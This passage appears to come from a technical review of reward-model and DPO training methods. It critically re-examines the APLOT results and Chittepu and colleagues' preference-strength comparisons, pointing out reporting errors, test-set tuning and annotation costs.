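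| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Margin from dataset scores | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 61.1 |
| Average of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| Text-generation term | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

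APLOT scores highest on every test, and on RewardBench it beats the plain loss by almost 10 points. However, Li and colleagues trained only the model in the last row. They copied the other rows from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). That paper proposed the method in the fifth row, which keeps training the reward model to generate the chosen answers so that it doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining.

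Li and colleagues made two copying mistakes. They describe the second row as a fixed margin of 1, but Yang and colleagues calculated these margins from the scores that Unified-Feedback provides for each answer. The row is therefore a baseline with strength labels, though not a clean comparison with human-rated margins. Li and colleagues also list a RewardBench score of 70.8 for one version of the text-generation method, which would make it the best baseline, but Yang and colleagues got this score with 400,000 pairs, ten times as many. Their best result with 40,000 pairs was 69.5, from a version with a simpler output layer, so this mistake makes APLOT's lead look smaller than it was.

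APLOT's own RewardBench score also appears to be wrong. Li and colleagues report 74.1, but their four category scores (97.2, 42.5, 80.8 and 72.2) average 73.2. With that average, APLOT leads the plain loss by 8.7 points.

The two groups also trained their models differently. Yang and colleagues used batches of 16 pairs, so two passes through the data took 5,000 steps, compared with 625 steps for batches of 128. Their learning rate was 0.00001. Li and colleagues give theirs as 0.00004 in the text but 0.000002 in a table. They report testing on 1,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, whereas Yang and colleagues used 8,000. But an accuracy of 73.84% is impossible on 1,000 pairs, so Li and colleagues may have used the larger set too.

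RewardBench scores also vary a lot in this setting. One of Yang and colleagues' other models scored 66.6, but 61.7 with a simpler output layer and a smaller weight on the text-generation term. Some of APLOT's lead may therefore come from the training settings or luck, but the lead is large and consistent enough that the method, as coded, may well have helped.

However, APLOT gained less over the plain loss on hard chat (5 points) than on safety (21 points) or reasoning (7 points), even though hard chat is closest to the similar answers where the theory predicts the most gain. Its accuracy on hard chat was only 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. The text-generation method reached 41.9% with the same amount of data. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for pairs with similar answers.

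Yang and colleagues' results also show how well margins from strength labels work. For Gemma, the margin raised the RewardBench score by 1.6 points with 40,000 pairs and by 2.0 points with 400,000. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it lowered the score by 5.4 and 1.8 points, respectively. Yang and colleagues conclude that the margin doesn't improve results consistently. The text-generation term worked better, raising Mistral's score from 68.2 to 78.4 with 40,000 pairs. This supports the suspicion that the similar term in the Act-Adaptive Margin method accounts for part of that method's gain.

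Li and colleagues also varied γ and found that 0.5 gave the highest accuracy on Unified-Feedback, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which suggests that similarity and score gap both contribute. But they used the same tests to compare APLOT with other methods, so they apparently tuned γ on the test data. Yang and colleagues similarly compared weights for their text-generation term on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

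### Results on a larger model

APLOT made almost no difference in the best controlled comparison, which uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. The reward model trained with APLOT scored 92.1 on RewardBench, while Skywork's own reward model, trained from the same language model on the same data but with the plain loss, scored 92.5. Li and colleagues' table also lists Llama-3.1-BT-RM-8B, which appears from its name to be another Bradley-Terry model of the same size, at 91.8.

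Li and colleagues then used APLOT to continue training Skywork's finished reward model on the same data, and report that its score rose from 92.5 to 94.4. The category scores average 93.4, so the gain is apparently 0.9 points, not 1.9. Hard chat rose from 87.3 to 89.0 and safety from 90.6 to 93.2, while ordinary chat fell from 95.8 to 93.9. They didn't continue training the same model with the plain loss, so the improvement may come from the extra training.

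Better data had a similar or larger effect. Liu and colleagues list a score of 93.1 for the version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model trained on cleaned data. Their 2025 model of the same size, trained with the plain loss on 26 million curated pairs, scored 96.4.

The same goes for RM-Bench. Li and colleagues report that refinement raised Skywork's score from 70.1 to 72.1, though the category scores average 71.9. Liu and colleagues measured the original Skywork model at 71.8, so the two groups' scores for the same model differ by nearly as much as the reported gain. The 2025 Skywork model scored 92.8.

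Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy during training on 40,000 of the Skywork pairs. APLOT and PointMargin passed 90% in less than half an epoch, while the baselines took at least one epoch to approach that level. After almost two epochs, APLOT was above 94% and the baselines were between 88% and 92%. This comparison is fairer than the one on Gemma because the baselines are Li and colleagues' own.

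The plot is a weak test of agreement with people if the validation pairs come from the same collection. According to Liu and colleagues, 73% of the Skywork pairs are from the Magpie datasets, where another reward model, ArmoRM, scored five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected ones. High accuracy on these pairs therefore mostly measures agreement with ArmoRM. Picking the best and worst answers also tends to exclude close calls. The collection also includes about 8,500 pairs from OffsetBias, whose rejected answers look good but contain specific errors. Accuracy on those pairs would have tested APLOT's purpose more directly.

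### Training with wrong labels

Mislabelled pairs tend to look hard, so wrong labels should be a problem for APLOT's intended rule, as they are for the batch average. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim that APLOT is more robust to label noise. They added 20% noise to 20,000 Skywork pairs and trained a reward model with each method.

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Average |
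|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 71.5 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| Fixed margin | 70.4 | 77.6 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| Extra term for high chosen scores | 71.1 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| APLOT | 71.8 | 81.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 |

APLOT beat the plain loss by 3.8 points on average, but by only 0.3 points on Unified-Feedback. Most of the average lead comes from HHH-Alignment, where the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 192 pairs. If the test set is that size, APLOT got 157 pairs right, compared with 140 for the plain loss and 152 for the extra term. APLOT's lead over the plain loss is probably not just chance, but it beat the extra term by only five pairs.

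The experiment also doesn't isolate robustness to noise, because Li and colleagues don't report how the same models do without the added noise. A method that is better on these tests in general would score higher with or without wrong labels.

In the noise experiment, the plain loss had half as many training pairs, a fifth of them noisy, yet it scored 2.6 to 3.6 points higher than the copied plain baseline in the Gemma comparison, even on Unified-Feedback's own test set. The training data differ, and Li and colleagues don't state which language model they used here, so a larger model may explain the higher scores. But if they used Gemma again, much of APLOT's lead in the Gemma comparison could come from differences between the two groups' training setups.

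### Choosing and training on answers

A reward model that does well on fixed tests can still fail when a language model searches for answers that the reward model scores highly. Li and colleagues tested this by training reward models on 40,000 Skywork preference pairs and using them to pick the best of N answers, with N ranging from 1 to 405. They sampled the answers to 300 prompts from two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and scored the selected answers with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model.

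The quality of APLOT's selections kept rising over the whole range of N, while several baselines levelled off or declined with the larger chat model once N exceeded about 20. This suggests that APLOT's highest scores are less often mistakes. But the judge was trained on the same Skywork collection as the reward models it judged, so any biases that both learned from the data wouldn't count against a selection.

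Li and colleagues also used reward models to train a chat model, OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, with PPO on 20,000 prompts. The chat model's average score over nine benchmarks was 55.7 before this training, 56.9 after training with Skywork's reward model and 58.6 after training with APLOT's. APLOT's version scored higher than Skywork's on seven of the nine. More than 40% of its average gain over Skywork's version came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, of which it solved ten more. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 3.2 points lower.

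These benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they don't show whether people would prefer the resulting answers. Li and colleagues don't say whether the reward model was the one trained from scratch or the one refined from Skywork's, which had more training. Their appendix describes the same PPO experiment with a second chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they report no results for it.

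## Margins from asking which of two preferences is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues show annotators two preference pairs, with the chosen and rejected answers marked, and ask which preference is stronger instead of asking for a rating. They call the resulting label a preference over preferences. Nearly everyone could say that the preference for a correct drug dose over a lethal one is stronger than the preference between two birthday messages, though few could say whether it deserves a margin of 3 or 5. Unlike APLOT's margins, these labels add new information about the pairs, but annotators have to provide them.

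In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chittepu and colleagues trace the idea to MACBETH, a decision analysis method from the 1990s. Users of MACBETH judge how much more attractive one option is than another, using only verbal answers from "very weak" to "extreme". The method then searches for numerical values that preserve the order of the answers, so that a "strong" difference is larger than a "weak" one. These judgments are closer to Meta's four-point grade than to a comparison of two preferences, but both MACBETH and the method of Chittepu and colleagues use only the order of the differences, not their size.

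Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that comparisons between differences determine a scale of values, except for its zero point and its unit. In principle, then, ordering preferences by strength is nearly enough to set their margins. The missing unit matters, though, because under the Bradley-Terry loss a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. Knowing that one preference is stronger than another doesn't settle whether its margin should be 0.1 or 3. Chittepu and colleagues take the size of the margin from the scores of the model being trained, so their method is still partly circular.

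*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar question for reinforcement learning. A person looks at two pairs of trajectories (recordings of what an agent did), says which pair is easier to tell apart, and gives a preference for that pair only. This spares people the hardest choices. Chittepu and colleagues instead start from pairs that already have binary labels.

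### The weaker pair's gap becomes the margin

Let Δ_s be the score gap of the stronger preference and Δ_w that of the weaker one. The loss is

−log σ(Δ_s − sg[Δ_w])

where sg is the stop-gradient. This is the usual margin loss on the stronger pair, with the weaker pair's gap as the margin. If an annotator judges pair A stronger than pair D, A gets a margin of 1.0 and its gradient weight rises from 0.12 to 0.27. D gets no push from this comparison. The two pairs can have different prompts, because the loss compares gaps and not the scores of answers to different prompts.

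Suppose the annotator ranks the four example preferences A, D, B, C from strongest to weakest. The six possible comparisons then give these weights:

| Stronger pair | Weaker pair | Margin | Weight on the stronger pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.12 |
| D | B | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| D | C | 0 | 0.27 |
| B | C | 0 | 0.38 |

C's gap is −0.5, but the method replaces negative margins with 0. A gets 36% of the total push, D 41% and B 24%. C gets none because it is never the stronger pair, so the model can learn C's preference only from similar pairs. Under the plain loss, C had the largest share, at 45%.

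Most of this shift comes from repeating pairs rather than from the margins. A appears three times as the stronger pair, D twice and B once. With these repetitions, the plain loss would already give shares of 28%, 42% and 30%. The margins then raise A's share from 28% to 36%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to the scaled loss, which also gives strong preferences more weight. Their experiments include the scaled loss but not plain DPO on the same repeated pairs, which would separate the effect of the margins from that of the repetition.

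### Keeping the margins stable

The method needs a stop-gradient for the same reason the batch average does. Without the stop-gradient and the limit on negative margins, the six comparisons in the example would push A's gap by +0.53, D's by +0.29, B's by −0.29 and C's by −0.53. Training would shrink B's gap even though the model ranks B correctly, and it would push C further towards the wrong answer.

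Kaufmann and colleagues protect the weaker preferences differently. Their ranking loss adds an imaginary preference, ranked last, with a gap fixed at 0. The loss pushes every real preference, including the weakest, towards a gap above 0, so C would remain in training.

Even with a stop-gradient, the margins can grow without limit. D's gap has to exceed B's, and A's has to exceed D's, so an increase in a smaller gap raises the margins for the larger ones. Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode, so they clip the margins to between 0 and 10. The upper limit is loose, since a gap of 10 means a preference probability above 99.99%, and it probably matters only when training is already going wrong.

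They also compute the margins with a second copy of the model that changes slowly. After each step, each parameter in the copy is set to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the value in the model being trained, so the copy takes about 70 steps to make up half of any difference. With 120,000 comparisons and 64 per step, training takes 1,875 steps, and the copy is never far behind. Using the copy requires memory for a second model and an extra pass through it at each step. Under DPO all the gaps are zero at the start, so the method begins as plain DPO on the repeated pairs, and the margins appear only as the gaps grow.

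### Choosing what to compare

A dataset of 60,000 preferences has about 1.8 billion possible pairs of preferences to compare. Chittepu and colleagues use k comparisons for each preference, usually k = 2, and choose them in one of two ways.

Under random sampling, a labeller compares two preferences drawn at random and picks the stronger. Each preference appears in four comparisons on average, and the model trains on it directly only when it is the stronger. The model therefore trains about four times on the strongest preference, twice on a middling one and never on the weakest. By this estimate, the model never trains directly on about a quarter of all preferences.

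Iterative sampling goes through the preferences and compares each with k weaker ones, so that all of them appear equally often as the stronger pair. This is easy when the strengths are already known. Otherwise, an annotator has to keep comparing the chosen preference with others until it has come out stronger k times. If a preference is stronger than only a tenth of the others, each usable label takes about ten comparisons. Across 60,000 preferences, the average would be about 12 comparisons per usable label, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to make annotation easier.

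For their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparisons from the scores in UltraFeedback and excluded any two preferences whose score differences were within one point of each other. A preference whose own answers differ by less than a point can therefore never be the stronger one. With either way of sampling, the exclusion removes the weakest preferences from direct training, much like the filter Meta used for Llama 3. This may help, since *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) shows pairs from the same dataset in which both answers scored 7.0, so the label is close to arbitrary. But the baselines trained on every pair, so the filtering could explain some of the difference in results.

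### Results with labels derived from scores

The table adds the two sampling methods to the earlier comparison of DPO losses on Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy is on unseen UltraFeedback pairs. The win rates against plain DPO are based on scores from UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as UltraFeedback. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| DPO loss | Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
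|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.15 | 75.5 | | 11.7 |
| Margin from the dataset's scores | 71.85 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 79.97 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.09 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Random sampling produced the best answers, and iterative sampling had by far the best accuracy. According to Chittepu and colleagues, iterative sampling classifies more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones, which they think overfits to noisy labels and makes the model's own answers worse. They recommend random sampling for better answers, and iterative sampling when the only goal is to classify pairs like those in the training data.

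Random sampling's win rate is 1.1 points higher than that of the dataset's own margins, but each win rate has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. These uncertainties are labelled confidence intervals in the paper's tables and standard deviations in its checklist, but the difference isn't statistically significant in either case. Random sampling's leads on RewardBench and AlpacaEval are clearer. The pattern was the same with Llama-3.1-8B, where the win rates were 63% for random sampling, 59% for the dataset's margins and 56% for iterative sampling.

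These comparisons come from the same scores as the margins they are tested against, so they contain no information that the scores lack and include every error in the scores. The experiment therefore tests a different way of using ratings, and can't show that people give better labels when they compare preferences. It suggests that a developer who already has ratings could convert them to comparisons without collecting more labels.

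The jump in accuracy from 71% to 80% probably comes from which pairs iterative sampling selects and how often. In one test, Chittepu and colleagues reversed a random share of the comparison labels, up to half, at which point the labels were random. The accuracy of iterative sampling still rose slightly, so the gain can't come from knowing which preferences are stronger. The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of question. On RewardBench, iterative sampling gained 12 points over plain DPO in the chat category but lost 6 in reasoning.

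The appendix supports the trade-off with a bound on the error rate for unseen pairs, which assumes a linear reward function. The bound contains the term

√(Σ 1/m_i²)

where m_i is the margin of pair i. Small margins make this sum large, and iterative sampling includes more weak preferences, so the bound favours random sampling. But a bound of this kind applies to unseen pairs from the same source as the training data, which is exactly where iterative sampling did better by 9 points. Chittepu and colleagues reply that the effect is more pronounced on data that differ from the training set, but the theorem doesn't cover such data. It also requires every margin to be above zero, whereas clipping sets some to exactly zero. The theory is at best an intuition for why one might not want to dwell on weak preferences.

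### How much the labels matter

Reversing labels at random did lower the win rate of random sampling, which is what one would expect if the strength information were helping. A more realistic noise test gave a different answer. There the chance of a correct label was

σ((difference in strength) / τ)

so mistakes were most common when the two preferences were about equally strong. For two preferences that differ by 3 points, the label is right 95% of the time at τ = 1 but only 55% of the time at τ = 16. As τ rose from 1 to 16, random sampling's win rate went up from 56% to 59%, and iterative sampling's accuracy from 80.6% to 84.3%.

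Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to annotator noise, but if nearly random labels work as well as nearly correct ones, the labels can't be contributing much. The noise test doesn't report a noise-free result, and all its win rates for random sampling are below the 62.4% in the main results. A fixed margin of 1, which uses no strength information, beats plain DPO 55% of the time, so a good part of the method's advantage may come from simply having a margin. The drop from 62.4% suggests that accurate labels add some further benefit, unless the runs differed in some other way.

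### Labels from GPT-4.1-mini

To test the method with a real annotator, Chittepu and colleagues drew 5,000 preferences from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare random pairs of them, again with k = 2. The instructions define a stronger preference as one where the chosen answer is clearly better, and give the example of a request for a poem about dogs where the rejected answer is about cats. GPT-4.1-mini could also declare a tie.

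In the revised paper, the resulting model won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the best baseline won 56.9%. The 2025 version reported 65% and 58%. The model did no better than the baselines on accuracy or RewardBench. In the 2025 version, for example, accuracy was 63% with or without the comparisons of preference strength, and the RewardBench score was 73.5, compared with 73.9 for plain DPO.

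The baselines in this experiment may simply have had too little training. With k = 2 the method trains on 10,000 examples, while a baseline that goes through 5,000 preferences once makes only 78 updates. On the full dataset, giving the baselines a second pass didn't close the gap, but Chittepu and colleagues report that check only for the full dataset. Their experiment with 7,500 preferences shows how much the amount of training matters when data are scarce:

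| Training | Examples seen | Accuracy (%) | Win rate against plain DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 7,500 | 64 | |
| Margin from the dataset's scores | 7,500 | 65 | 60 |
| Random sampling, k = 1 | 7,500 | 67 | 57 |
| Random sampling, k = 2 | 15,000 | 66 | 71 |
| Random sampling, k = 4 | 30,000 | 66 | 77 |
| Random sampling, k = 16 | 120,000 | 66 | 72 |

When both methods train on 7,500 examples, comparing preferences gives a lower win rate than using the dataset's margins. It gives a higher one only when it trains for longer. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the rise to better margin estimates from more comparisons, but extra updates would be a simpler explanation. Training plain DPO for two or four passes over the 7,500 preferences would test it. Extra updates cannot explain the 2-point gain in accuracy at k = 1, so that gain is the better evidence that the method helps on small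 datasets, though the appendix gives no error bars for it.

### DPO and separate reward models

All these experiments use DPO. Chittepu and colleagues write down the same loss for a separate reward model but don't train one, so whether it would help there is untested.

The win rates are a poor guide to whether these margins would help a separate reward model. Under DPO, a wider score gap means that the language model has moved further from its starting point, so a margin acts somewhat like a smaller β. If β was too high, any margin could improve the answers without making the model a better judge of them. A separate reward model can improve only by putting more answers in the right order. Random sampling ordered unseen UltraFeedback pairs no better than plain DPO, though its gain of 3.4 points on RewardBench is more encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the closest test on an actual reward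 model. Their ranking loss helped when preference strengths came from annotator agreement, but did not clearly help when annotators stated the strengths themselves.

Other DPO methods vary the loss from pair to pair without asking anyone which of two preferences is stronger. Amini and colleagues subtract an offset that grows with the difference between two answers' scores, which come from a reward model or from people, and they report the largest gains when there are few pairs. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *AlphaDPO*, change the reference distribution, which gives each pair its own margin. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains a reward model and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by σ(c·h)/σ(h), where h is the reward model's score gap and c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. Despite its name, the method weights the loss mildly rather than subtracting a margin.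 With c = 2, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.17, and with c = 0.5, a pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.83. Rho reports gains of 10% to 33% over the next-best method, but only on generating positive film reviews.

### The cost of comparing preferences

Comparing preferences is appealing because it requires less precision than rating them. Someone who calls nearly every preference "much better" can still say which of two is stronger, so differences in how people use a scale have little effect. This would address the mismatch between NVIDIA's two groups of annotators. But Kaufmann and colleagues avoided the same problem with ordinary grades, by comparing only those from the same annotator, and still saw no clear gain.

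Chittepu and colleagues' experiments used no human labels, so there is no direct evidence that people find the task easier or do it more consistently. Feng and colleagues likewise only expect their question to be less demanding. In a robotics study reported in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people found it slightly but consistently easier to choose between two options, with "about equal" allowed, than to mark the strength of their preference on a slider. However, the robot learned significantly more from the slider answers. The participants also compared two trajectories at a time, rather than two pairs of long texts.

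Each comparison covers two prompts and four answers, so at k = 2, or two comparisons per preference, an annotator reads eight answers. At the speed measured for long answers, 419 seconds per pair, this would take about 28 minutes per preference. By contrast, grading a preference's strength adds less than 36 seconds if the annotator is already choosing between the answers.

Comparisons would still cost about four times as much as grades on an old dataset, where even grading requires rereading everything. Comparisons for HH-RLHF would cost around $430,000 with human annotators, versus $107,000 for grades, or $38,000 with GPT-4 at its 2023 price, versus $9,600. For the same amount of reading, a developer could collect four independent grades per pair. Their average would have a reliability of about 0.79 by the formula used for HelpSteer2's votes, compared with 0.49 for a single grade. Comparisons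 would be worth the money only if they were more informative than the average of four grades.

It would be cheaper to collect these comparisons while annotators label the pairs. After every four pairs, an annotator could pick the strongest and weakest of the four preferences, which takes little extra reading because they have already read the answers. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, or 1.25 per preference, slightly more than the smallest number Chittepu and colleagues tried.
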